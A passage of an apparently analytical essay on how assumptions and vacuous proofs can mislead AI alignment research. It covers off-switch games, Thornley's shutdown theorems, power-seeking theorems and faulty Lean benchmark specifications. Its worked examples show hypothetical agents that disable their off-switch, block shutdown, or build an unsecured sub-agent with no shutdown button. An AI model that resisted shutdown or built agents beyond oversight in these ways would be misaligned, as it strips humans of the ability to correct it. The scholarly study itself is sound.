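Pfleiderer objects to how people use some economic models. A "bookshelf" model only derives results from assumptions, which nobody need believe. Before people apply it to the economy, they should filter it by asking whether its assumptions fit what they already know and whether it omits anything important. A model becomes a *chameleon* when people draw policy conclusions from it but defend it as mere theory whenever someone questions its assumptions. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. A theorist Q derives X from certain assumptions, and others begin to write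 "Q shows that X". If a sceptic challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X deserves belief until data refute it.

In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) replied to *Chameleons* (2020), the journal version of Pfleiderer's essay. They argued that economists should not reject a model in advance just because its assumptions look unrealistic, and should test it rigorously against data wherever possible. Pfleiderer had argued that economists rarely have data good enough to decide between models. Alignment researchers have even less to test against when they prove theorems about systems that do not exist yet, so they depend more on judging the assumptions directly.

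### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the robot the goal of maximizing the human's utility and left it uncertain what that utility is. The robot has the same three moves as Nayebi's assistant: it can act at once, which includes disabling the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait, in which case the human either allows the proposed action or switches the robot off.

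As an illustration, suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the human always knows whether the action is good or bad, she allows it only when it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot waits. Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows exactly the actions that do not harm her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. This is because waiting gives the robot free information about the action, which never makes a decision worse on average.

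The result depends on how reliable the human is. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

Waiting is better than acting, which is worth 7, only if the human's error rate e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If she errs more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass her for what it takes to be her own good. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that has learned a lot about what people want therefore has little reason to wait for them.

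Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not hide this. They called the rational human a strong assumption and gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They went on to model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. In the illustration, if β = 5, she blocks the good action 12 percent of the time and allows the bad one 2 percent of the time. Waiting is worth about 7.9, and the robot still waits. If β = 10, those rates rise to 27 and 12 percent, waiting is worth only about 6.3, and the robot acts without her.

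Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot certain of the action's value will wait only for a rational human (Corollary 1). For this robot, "the human is rational" and "waiting is best" are equivalent, so assuming the first to prove the second would beg the question in Rushby's strict sense. They state the equivalence openly and conclude that robots should be uncertain about their objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms their conclusion in a more realistic model, in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

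In the illustration, once the other numbers are fixed, assuming that e is below 2/11 is also equivalent to the conclusion, so Rushby's formal test flags it. The assumption is still legitimate, because someone could measure how often people misjudge such actions without knowing what the robot will do. That measurement would be the kind of independent reason Rushby asks about.

### A robot with the wrong model

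Theorem 1 has another assumption that is harder to defend. The robot's initial beliefs about the action's value have to match the true probabilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if a programmer makes a mistake there. (CIRL is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by watching what she does.)

In Carey's game the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. The robot's reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with the error is still uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but both values are better than the safe action, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In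 5 percent of all cases the human therefore loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything she can gain in the other cases.

Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty robot assigns a higher expected value to continuing and ignores the instruction. Carey then made the robot obey shutdown instructions automatically, whatever its beliefs. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. She gets 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so she averages 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works, it does so, and the human again loses points on average.

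People want a shutdown button for the cases in which every other safeguard has failed, including the robot's model of what they want. Theorem 1 assumes this model is right, so it leaves out the cases that matter most. Carey concluded that such theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module to one that depends on an entire set of beliefs being free of errors.

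Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later turned the assumption about the human into a requirement on the agent. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever she has reason to expect that continuing would be worse.
- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility on average.

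The proof that such an agent benefits the human is short. Because she is vigilant and the agent obeys, she does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Because the agent is cautious, always shutting down would be worth at least 0. Nearly all the difficulty is in satisfying the conditions, and Carey and Everitt say that applying the idea depends on whether anyone can approximate vigilance and caution in practice. They also point out that the conditions don't rule out an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant human would still prefer to let it run.

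### The argument that capable agents maximize utility

Much of the worry about shutdown begins with the claim that a capable agent will maximize expected utility. The usual support for it is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. It has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
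- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.

An agent that meets all four acts as if it gave each outcome a numerical utility and chose the lottery with the highest average.

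The *coherence argument* adds a reason why capable agents would meet these conditions. Suppose an agent will pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. After three swaps it has its vanilla back and less money. A capable agent would notice that it was losing money for nothing and change its behavior. According to the argument, agents that start out violating the conditions will come to behave like utility maximizers.

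The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness and that the argument does not show why a capable agent needs it. In his example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No set of utilities fits this pattern, because if pistachio scored the same as each mint, the two mints would have to score the same too. Thornley calls the lack of preference between pistachio and either mint a gap. It differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option does not create a preference.

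A defender of the coherence argument can reply that agents with such gaps also lose out. A person holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she started with. Thornley answers that an agent can prevent this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Such an agent keeps the pistachio, and its preferences remain incomplete. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect present choices. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

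A critic of Thornley's work argued instead that an agent following Thornley's rule is equivalent to a utility maximizer if an outcome includes the whole history of what the agent did and which options it passed up. Thornley accepts this, but points out that the same move works for any agent. One can give a utility of 1 to every history that the agent's behaviour could produce and 0 to every other. The agent then maximizes expected utility whatever it does, even if it forever pays to swap ice creams in a cycle that returns it to the one it started with.

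The argument's force depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are flavours, it yields a real prediction, that a capable agent will stop going in circles, but completeness is then a substantial assumption. Every agent meets the conditions if outcomes are entire histories, so the argument then predicts nothing. Someone who defends the conditions by treating outcomes as histories, then draws conclusions about agents that care about flavours or about staying switched on, is using a chameleon in Pfleiderer's sense.

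The critic counted history as part of the outcome because he wanted agents that care about keeping a certain relationship with the people in charge of them. Such agents could maximize utility and still accept correction. Thornley doubts whether developers can reliably train such complicated preferences. On either view, we can't tell whether an agent will resist shutdown just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

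### Thornley's shutdown theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses assumptions in the opposite way. Thornley proves that agents meeting certain conditions will often interfere with their shutdown button, a conclusion he does not want to be true. He then asks which condition designers could drop.

In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will reliably try to get the outcome it prefers. The main step follows almost immediately from one of these conditions, which is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X.

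The First Theorem would matter little if agents seldom cared whether anyone pressed the button. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents often will care. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. For a life of either length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and do not depend on what other options are available, it can be indifferent about at most 6 pairs. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 to that short life. So in at least 30 pairs, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left unpressed.

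According to the Third Theorem, the time and energy that tampering takes may not deter the agent. Suppose an agent will sometimes give up a little now to achieve more later. If it also prefers continuing to being shut down at some point, it will give up at least that much to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley then goes through the conditions and asks of each whether a useful agent could violate it and whether that would help.

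| Condition | What it requires | Prospects of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | It could hardly be useful otherwise |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X | Seems necessary for sensible action under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | As in the coherence argument | Perhaps possible, but unlikely to help |
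| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery changes nothing | Perhaps possible, but unlikely to help |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It has no objection to tampering as such | Hard to be sure that a trained objection is strong and general enough |
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer | Some promise, but utility indifference takes this route and has known failures |
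| Minimal Patience | It sometimes gives up a little now for more later | It would seem to flail wildly otherwise |
| Completeness | It has no gaps in its preferences | The route Thornley was exploring |

Rushby's tests would probably flag Better Chances, because it supplies exactly what the main step of the First Theorem needs. That is an advantage here, since a condition that visibly produces an unwelcome result shows designers where they might intervene. (Reverse mathematics, which asks which axioms a theorem needs, uses assumptions in a similar way.) Nobody has an incentive to hide such a condition, whereas someone who proves a reassuring theorem may prefer that readers not look too closely at the condition behind it.

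### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley gave up completeness in a 2025 proposal to train agents that have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random between the two, which can be observed.

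He proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at any given time. It acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it is shut down.

In an invented example, an agent wants paperclips and expects to make 4 in a short life or 10 in a long one, each with probability 0.5. It can raise the chance of a long life to 0.9 by blocking its shutdown button, but the effort means one fewer paperclip either way. An ordinary maximizer expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. An agent with Neutrality+ ignores the change in probabilities. Blocking the button would give it 3 paperclips instead of 4 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone.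 The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent does this even though people would not have chosen its goal.

In Rushby's terms, POST is close to the conclusion, because an agent with no preference about the length of its life needs little more to be neutral about shutdown. But developers can check whether an agent chooses at random between short and long lives without first knowing whether it would resist shutdown, so they can get independent evidence for the premise.

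Thornley and his co-authors also have a method for training it. They give an agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and they prevent it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so it does best by varying its choices at random. In 2025 they reported that this worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. This is evidence that developers can train small systems to satisfy the premise. It doesn't establish that a much more capable agent would still satisfy the premise in unfamiliar situations, which the proof of Neutrality+ assumes.

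The critic who had redescribed outcomes as histories also raised a problem with an earlier version of the proposal. Suppose an agent can make paperclips fastest by building a second agent on an unsecured server. A simple utility maximizer takes 55,000 keystrokes to write, and an agent that accepts shutdown takes 99,000. The first agent builds the simple one because it is quicker, without intending to resist anyone. By the time people press the first agent's shutdown button, the second agent is already running and has no such button. Soares and colleagues had found the same weakness in utility indifference.

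Thornley replied that an agent of his kind will not sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing, so people have a better chance of catching it. The critic expected him to add that developers could train the agent to build only agents that accept shutdown, and asked how they would then avoid the training failures that the proposal was meant to get around.

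## How a proved statement comes to be read as a larger claim

A theorem with sound definitions and reasonable assumptions can still mislead people if one of its formal terms is also an everyday word. Readers may follow the definition through the proof but later remember the conclusion with the word's everyday meaning, which makes it a larger claim than the one proved. This has happened in alignment research with the word "power".

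Researchers had long argued that capable AI systems would pursue power whatever else they wanted, because power is a *convergent instrumental goal*, one that helps with almost any final goal. Sceptics answered that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### What POWER measures

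The model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy yields as much discounted reward as possible. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy yields starting from state s.

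Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is a common view among philosophers. They treated each reward function as a goal and averaged over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't influence the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is how well an agent could do from state s, averaged over goals, if it pursued each goal perfectly.

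Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left to A, or right to a junction that leads to B, C or D. All four are end states, so the agent stays forever in whichever one it reaches. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

### The swapping argument

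Now assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four end states in some order, and let the agent care only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 possible orders. The 10 falls on A in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy turns right. (An agent that cared only about the next step would compare A with the junction itself, and over all possible assignments each would win equally often.)

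The general proof pairs up assignments instead of counting them. If an assignment makes turning left optimal, swapping the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward on the right. Different assignments are paired with different ones, so turning left cannot be optimal under more assignments than turning right.

Turner and colleagues proved this for any environment where one branch's long-run options include a copy of the other's and the agent can't reach either set of options another way. For any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the branch with more options as favour the other. This is what "most" means in their theorems, so it can include a tie.

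The connection to shutdown comes from letting A stand for "switched off". An agent that is off stays off, so modellers usually represent shutdown as a single end state. For most permutations, the optimal policy avoids that state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in Pac-Man where moving left means death. Most permutations favour some other move, even though few of the resulting reward functions resemble the game's score.

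### Where POWER and optimal behaviour separate

Optimal agents sometimes move towards states with less POWER, although the title suggests that they move towards states with more. One reader of the paper imagined a car at the first of five stops on a one-way street. At each stop, it can stay put or drive on. If the driver is patient and the rewards are random, the best stop lies further along for four-fifths of reward functions, so driving on is usually optimal. But the car can't go back, so driving on lowers its POWER from 5/6 to 4/5.

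Turner replied that the main theorem does not apply here, because a car that waits can still reach all the later stops. He added that most optimal drivers never reach the last stop, which represents shutdown in the example. Both were right, but someone who knew only the paper's title would have expected the car to stay where it was. Turner and colleagues also prove in an appendix that seeking POWER can be a detour.

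The same reader pointed out that randomness can keep the theorem from applying. If a Pac-Man ghost moves at random, no policy is guaranteed to reach a particular final screen. The other moves then contain no exact copy of immediate death, whose outcome is certain, so the swap fails. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet.

### From the theorem to resisting correction

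Three further gaps separate the theorems from the worry that AI systems will take power:

- The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can observe only part of most real settings.
- The theorems count every permutation of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that some are likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.
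- The theorems don't show that agents will seize control from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone.

They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Yet in the same discussion they say that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." In the model, avoiding shutdown means only taking a different branch, which is different from resisting a person trying to press a button.

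Turner (2022) went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, arguing that most of the goals an agent could have conflict with human goals, so the theorems give reason to think that the agent "would very probably resist correction." Saying "very probably" turns a count of reward functions into a probability about a particular agent. That step is valid only if training selects goals in roughly the way that shuffling the rewards does. None of the theorems addresses whether it does.

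Turner had earlier written that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he explained that his results did not quite show this. One result was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against using the theorems to predict a catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, listed five challenges, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, revised the argument. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

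- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they will probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue useful goals to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Power in the formal sense is also compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales, since more options help with either goal.

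Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on representing shutdown as a single state. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If 100 such states replace A in the illustration above, the best reward falls in Dreamland for 100 of every 103 permutations. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to go there. If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and this applies to the original theorem too.

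A defender of the theorems could answer that real goals are more likely to be about the outside world than about which sheep the agent is counting. This is plausible, but the swapping argument was supposed to work without any claim about which goals agents are likely to have.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. This matches the fork with one end state on the left and three on the right, so 18 of the 24 permutations give a crime the highest value. That doesn't mean he could easily have become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

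Turner and colleagues never claimed to have proved Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so these objections apply to what people infer from the theorems, not to the mathematics. The theorems do give someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals a reason not to assume that it will accept shutdown. But developers know something about those goals, because they choose the training data and test the results. How much this helps is an empirical question. Thorstad's evidence is that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do.

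Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a separate decision-theoretic account of power-seeking. He found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concluded that the claim might be of limited use for prediction.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with *retargetability*, showing that the restriction to optimal policies was unnecessary. Roughly, a decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others.

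In the example with rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, an agent that seeks the lowest reward also turns right in 18 of the 24 cases. Another agent picks at random between the two end states worth at least 5. A is one of those two in half the cases, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it also turns left only a quarter of the time. Neither agent is optimal, but the swap works for both. It would fail for an agent that turned left regardless of its rewards.

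The extended results cover agents that settle for a good enough outcome and, under certain modelling assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the objection that real systems are never optimal no longer applies. The results also no longer require the agent to observe everything. Thorstad's objection about permutations remains, because the theorem is still a count of possible settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

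### Whether capital letters help

Turner writes POWER for the formal quantity and "power" for the intuitive idea, and he recommended this convention to Holtman when they argued over the word "corrigible". He preferred to state the theorem about POWER and then argue separately that POWER is a reasonable stand-in for power, so as not to fool readers into thinking he had proved that optimal policies tend to seek power.

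Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing, in which authors use one word in both an informal and a formal sense and trust readers to tell them apart. He also doubted that it would help, because people who think a definition doesn't match their idea of a word will complain, he said, whether or not the word is in capitals.

The convention makes the gap visible and reminds the author to argue for the connection. But capitals help only people who read the paper closely. Turner and his co-authors also did not use them in the title, which is the sentence he said he wanted to avoid. Relying on readers, as Holtman does, is no safer, since experienced researchers misread his abstract.

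### How people have used the result

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how authors cite the theorems, so the evidence is individual cases. Thorstad lists the 2019 paper among academic works that defend concern about existential risk, and names it as one source of the argument that power-seeking agents will disempower humanity. According to the reader who proposed the one-way street, an influential critic of AI safety arguments read an early version as a formal statement of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Others have described the result more accurately. One speaker left out the conditions but limited the claim to options, saying that for a large class of objectives, a system has a strong reason to reach states with many more options.

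The same reader advised people not to cite the paper as formal proof of a core alignment argument. Turner agreed, but thought the warning no longer needed repeating, because he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most authors he knew.

Turner himself later became more critical of the work. Another researcher had told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. Turner had defended them as a useful simplification. He eventually wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that the mistake had made his work far less impactful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as statements about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

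Turner's main reason is that he now thinks the 2019 paper strongly made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts a system during training, and the trained system need not have it as a goal. He has added disclaimers to the paper, though he remains proud of it and considers it well written within its scope. He also hesitated to publicize the 2022 sequel because he had come to see the usual worries about utility maximization as subtly misguided and feared that "sharing this result will just make it worse."

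Turner has since put "power-seeking", "optimal" and "reward" on a list of terms that distort people's thinking about AI. He quotes a warning from the 1970s by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote that a programmer who names a program's main loop "understand" is begging the question. McDermott said the programmer should call it G0034 instead, then see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

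## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

When a computer checks proofs, mistakes in them become rare, but it checks only whether each proof establishes the statement it was given. A researcher can therefore have a flawless proof and still be wrong about the system or idea it was meant to cover. Nayebi's first claim about switch access had a valid proof even though the claim was empty, and Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems did not concern the proofs.

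### What the software certifies

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model first writes the definitions and the statement in a formal language. Then somebody writes a proof, often with the help of *tactics*, small programs that search for the next steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and its kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If every step passes, the statement follows from the definitions and the system's axioms.

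A *model checker* is a program that checks whether a system has a given property, without needing a written proof. An engineer describes the system, such as a circuit, as a set of states with possible moves between them, and writes down the property it should have. The program examines every state the system can reach, then either reports that the property holds or produces a sequence of moves that violates it. This result applies to the engineer's description, and the manufactured circuit may differ from it.

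As Coretto explained, the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the informal one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that in a Lean benchmark, the kernel also cannot check whether the original problem was correct or whether other software adds up the scores properly.

Proofs about programs have similar limits. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 verified systems in actual use. They point out that every success is relative to a particular specification and set of hypotheses. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, and a hypothesis may fail, for example if the compiler translates a correct program incorrectly. Huang and colleagues therefore avoid calling any program "bug-free".

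A machine-checked proof leaves two gaps. The specification may not express what its author meant, and other parts of the *trusted computing base*, which is everything the verification assumes to be correct, may have faults. Besides the specification, that base includes the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and any unverified code that connects the verified parts to the outside world.

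### Proofs from impossible conditions

Nayebi's claim about switch access was vacuous because it required nothing of the assistant. A statement is also vacuous if it can be proved only because its conditions can never be met. For example, a proof assistant will accept a proof of "If a number is greater than 5 and less than 3, the reactor is safe," because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. To see why, suppose P is both true and false, and let Q be any claim, such as "the reactor is safe." Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since P is also false, Q must be true.

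Hardware engineers met this problem early. A circuit that can never send a request satisfies the property "every request is eventually acknowledged", even if its acknowledgement logic is broken. To detect this, an engineer can replace "is eventually acknowledged" with a condition that is always false and run the model checker again. If the altered property also holds, the first result did not depend on the acknowledgement.

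In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the circuit's environment. The figure covers only early runs at one laboratory, so we can't infer from it how many vacuous specifications survive to the end of a project. It does show that trained engineers regularly produced them by accident, and an engineer has little reason to investigate a check that passes.

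A condition that looks harmless can contain a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of a combinatorics benchmark. The problem involved a sequence with smallest period N, meaning that N is the smallest number of places after which the sequence repeats. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. That included 0, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 places, so no sequence could meet the condition. A prover could therefore derive the answer from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

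### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

The contradiction that Mei and Douglas (2026) describe in *Beyond LLM Judge* was much harder to see. They were translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, into Lean. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. C(z) equals 0 at infinitely many complex numbers x + iy with x and y both positive. The handbook orders these zeros by increasing distance from 0 and gives formulas that approximate x and y for zeros far along the list.

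The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing x, but no such list exists. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix. According to the handbook's formulas, y approaches 0, falling from about 0.31 for the first zero to 0.07 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. The mirror images therefore have x arbitrarily close to 0. No zero has the smallest x, so none can come first in the list.

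Mei and Douglas had tested the statement before they proved it. One language model translated the Lean code into English without seeing the comments, and another compared the English with the handbook and labeled the statement faithful. The proof also compiled. They found the contradiction only when they reviewed the proof.

They then built a check for such cases. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement Q, about which Lean has no information, and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still works, it would also work for any other conclusion, including a false one, so the theorem's conditions must contradict each other. In their comparison, this check flagged the Fresnel theorem, which all the other methods accepted.

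The theorem would still have been flawed if it had followed the handbook's order exactly. A zero and its mirror image are equally far from 0, so no list of all the zeros can have strictly increasing distances either. The formulas describe only the zero in each pair that lies closer to the horizontal axis. A correct formal version has to exclude the other zero, an exclusion that readers of the handbook are expected to infer.

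The opaque-goal check needs a finished proof, so it can't help someone decide whether a statement is worth proving. It also misses a theorem with contradictory conditions if the proof doesn't use the contradiction. Mei and Douglas combine it with simpler tests, such as whether a standard tactic proves the theorem at once, but these raise false alarms. In a collection of 617 statements from research projects, their vacuity checks flagged 12, of which 4 had real defects.

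### The CLEVER audit

Most faulty specifications can be met but describe the wrong thing. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

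In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all the benchmark's tasks and asked them to explain every failure. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. They sent each finding to the benchmark's authors, who accepted all of them.

Some of the errors came from writing logic in Lean:

- In 15 specifications, a condition on the input is in the wrong place. One should require that *if* the number p is positive, the result is a certain remainder. It actually requires that p is positive *and* the result is that remainder. If a user enters p = 0, no program can satisfy this, because the program does not choose p.
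- In 12 specifications, parentheses are missing. Lean reads "A and B implies C" as "(A and B) implies C", even if the author meant "A and (B implies C)". If A requires the output to have the right length, an output of the wrong length makes "A and B" false and so satisfies the whole specification. In a task about removing vowels, an error of this kind let a program pass by returning an empty text.

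In 21 others, the author had formalized a different task. One specification required the midpoint between two extreme values when the task was to find a median, and another described decrypting a message when the program was supposed to encrypt it.

The main verdicts came from an agent that used Anthropic's Claude. The two other agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, between them also blamed the benchmark in 77 of the 81 flawed tasks. (The extra task had a sound specification but a faulty supporting function.)

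The people who wrote the benchmark had nothing to gain from any particular specification, so these were honest mistakes. Someone who needs a specification to yield a particular theorem has an added reason to overlook such mistakes. But the benchmark included complete correctness proofs for only 4 tasks, so hardly anyone had tried to prove anything from most of these specifications. Among specifications that a project has used for years, the share with errors is probably lower than half.

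In another 13 tasks the reference was sound, but the English allowed a different reading. One disagreement was over whether a list of numbers that stays level for a while still counts as steadily rising. Comparing formal statements can't show which reading is right here, because the intended concept was never settled.

CLEVER's equivalence test also allowed vacuous success. The test counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them on every input, so two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent however different they are. The Claude agent proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that meets each one.

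### Why proving finds only some of these errors

A specification that demands too much usually causes trouble when someone tries to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 benchmark statements that a formalization error had made unprovable, and both failed on all 20. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2.

A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. In the CLEVER audit, the Claude agent proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 flawed tasks. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 tasks where the error had probably weakened the specification, but in only 21 of the other 64. Comparing specifications with one another exposed far more errors than proving programs correct did.

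Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how the AI system Aristotle proved Problem 124, one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement Aristotle proved was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Conclusion-first research is vulnerable to errors of this weaker kind. A researcher who cannot prove the target result re-examines the definitions, but has less reason to do so after proving it, because that was the goal. An unexpectedly short proof may even look like a sign that the definitions are good.

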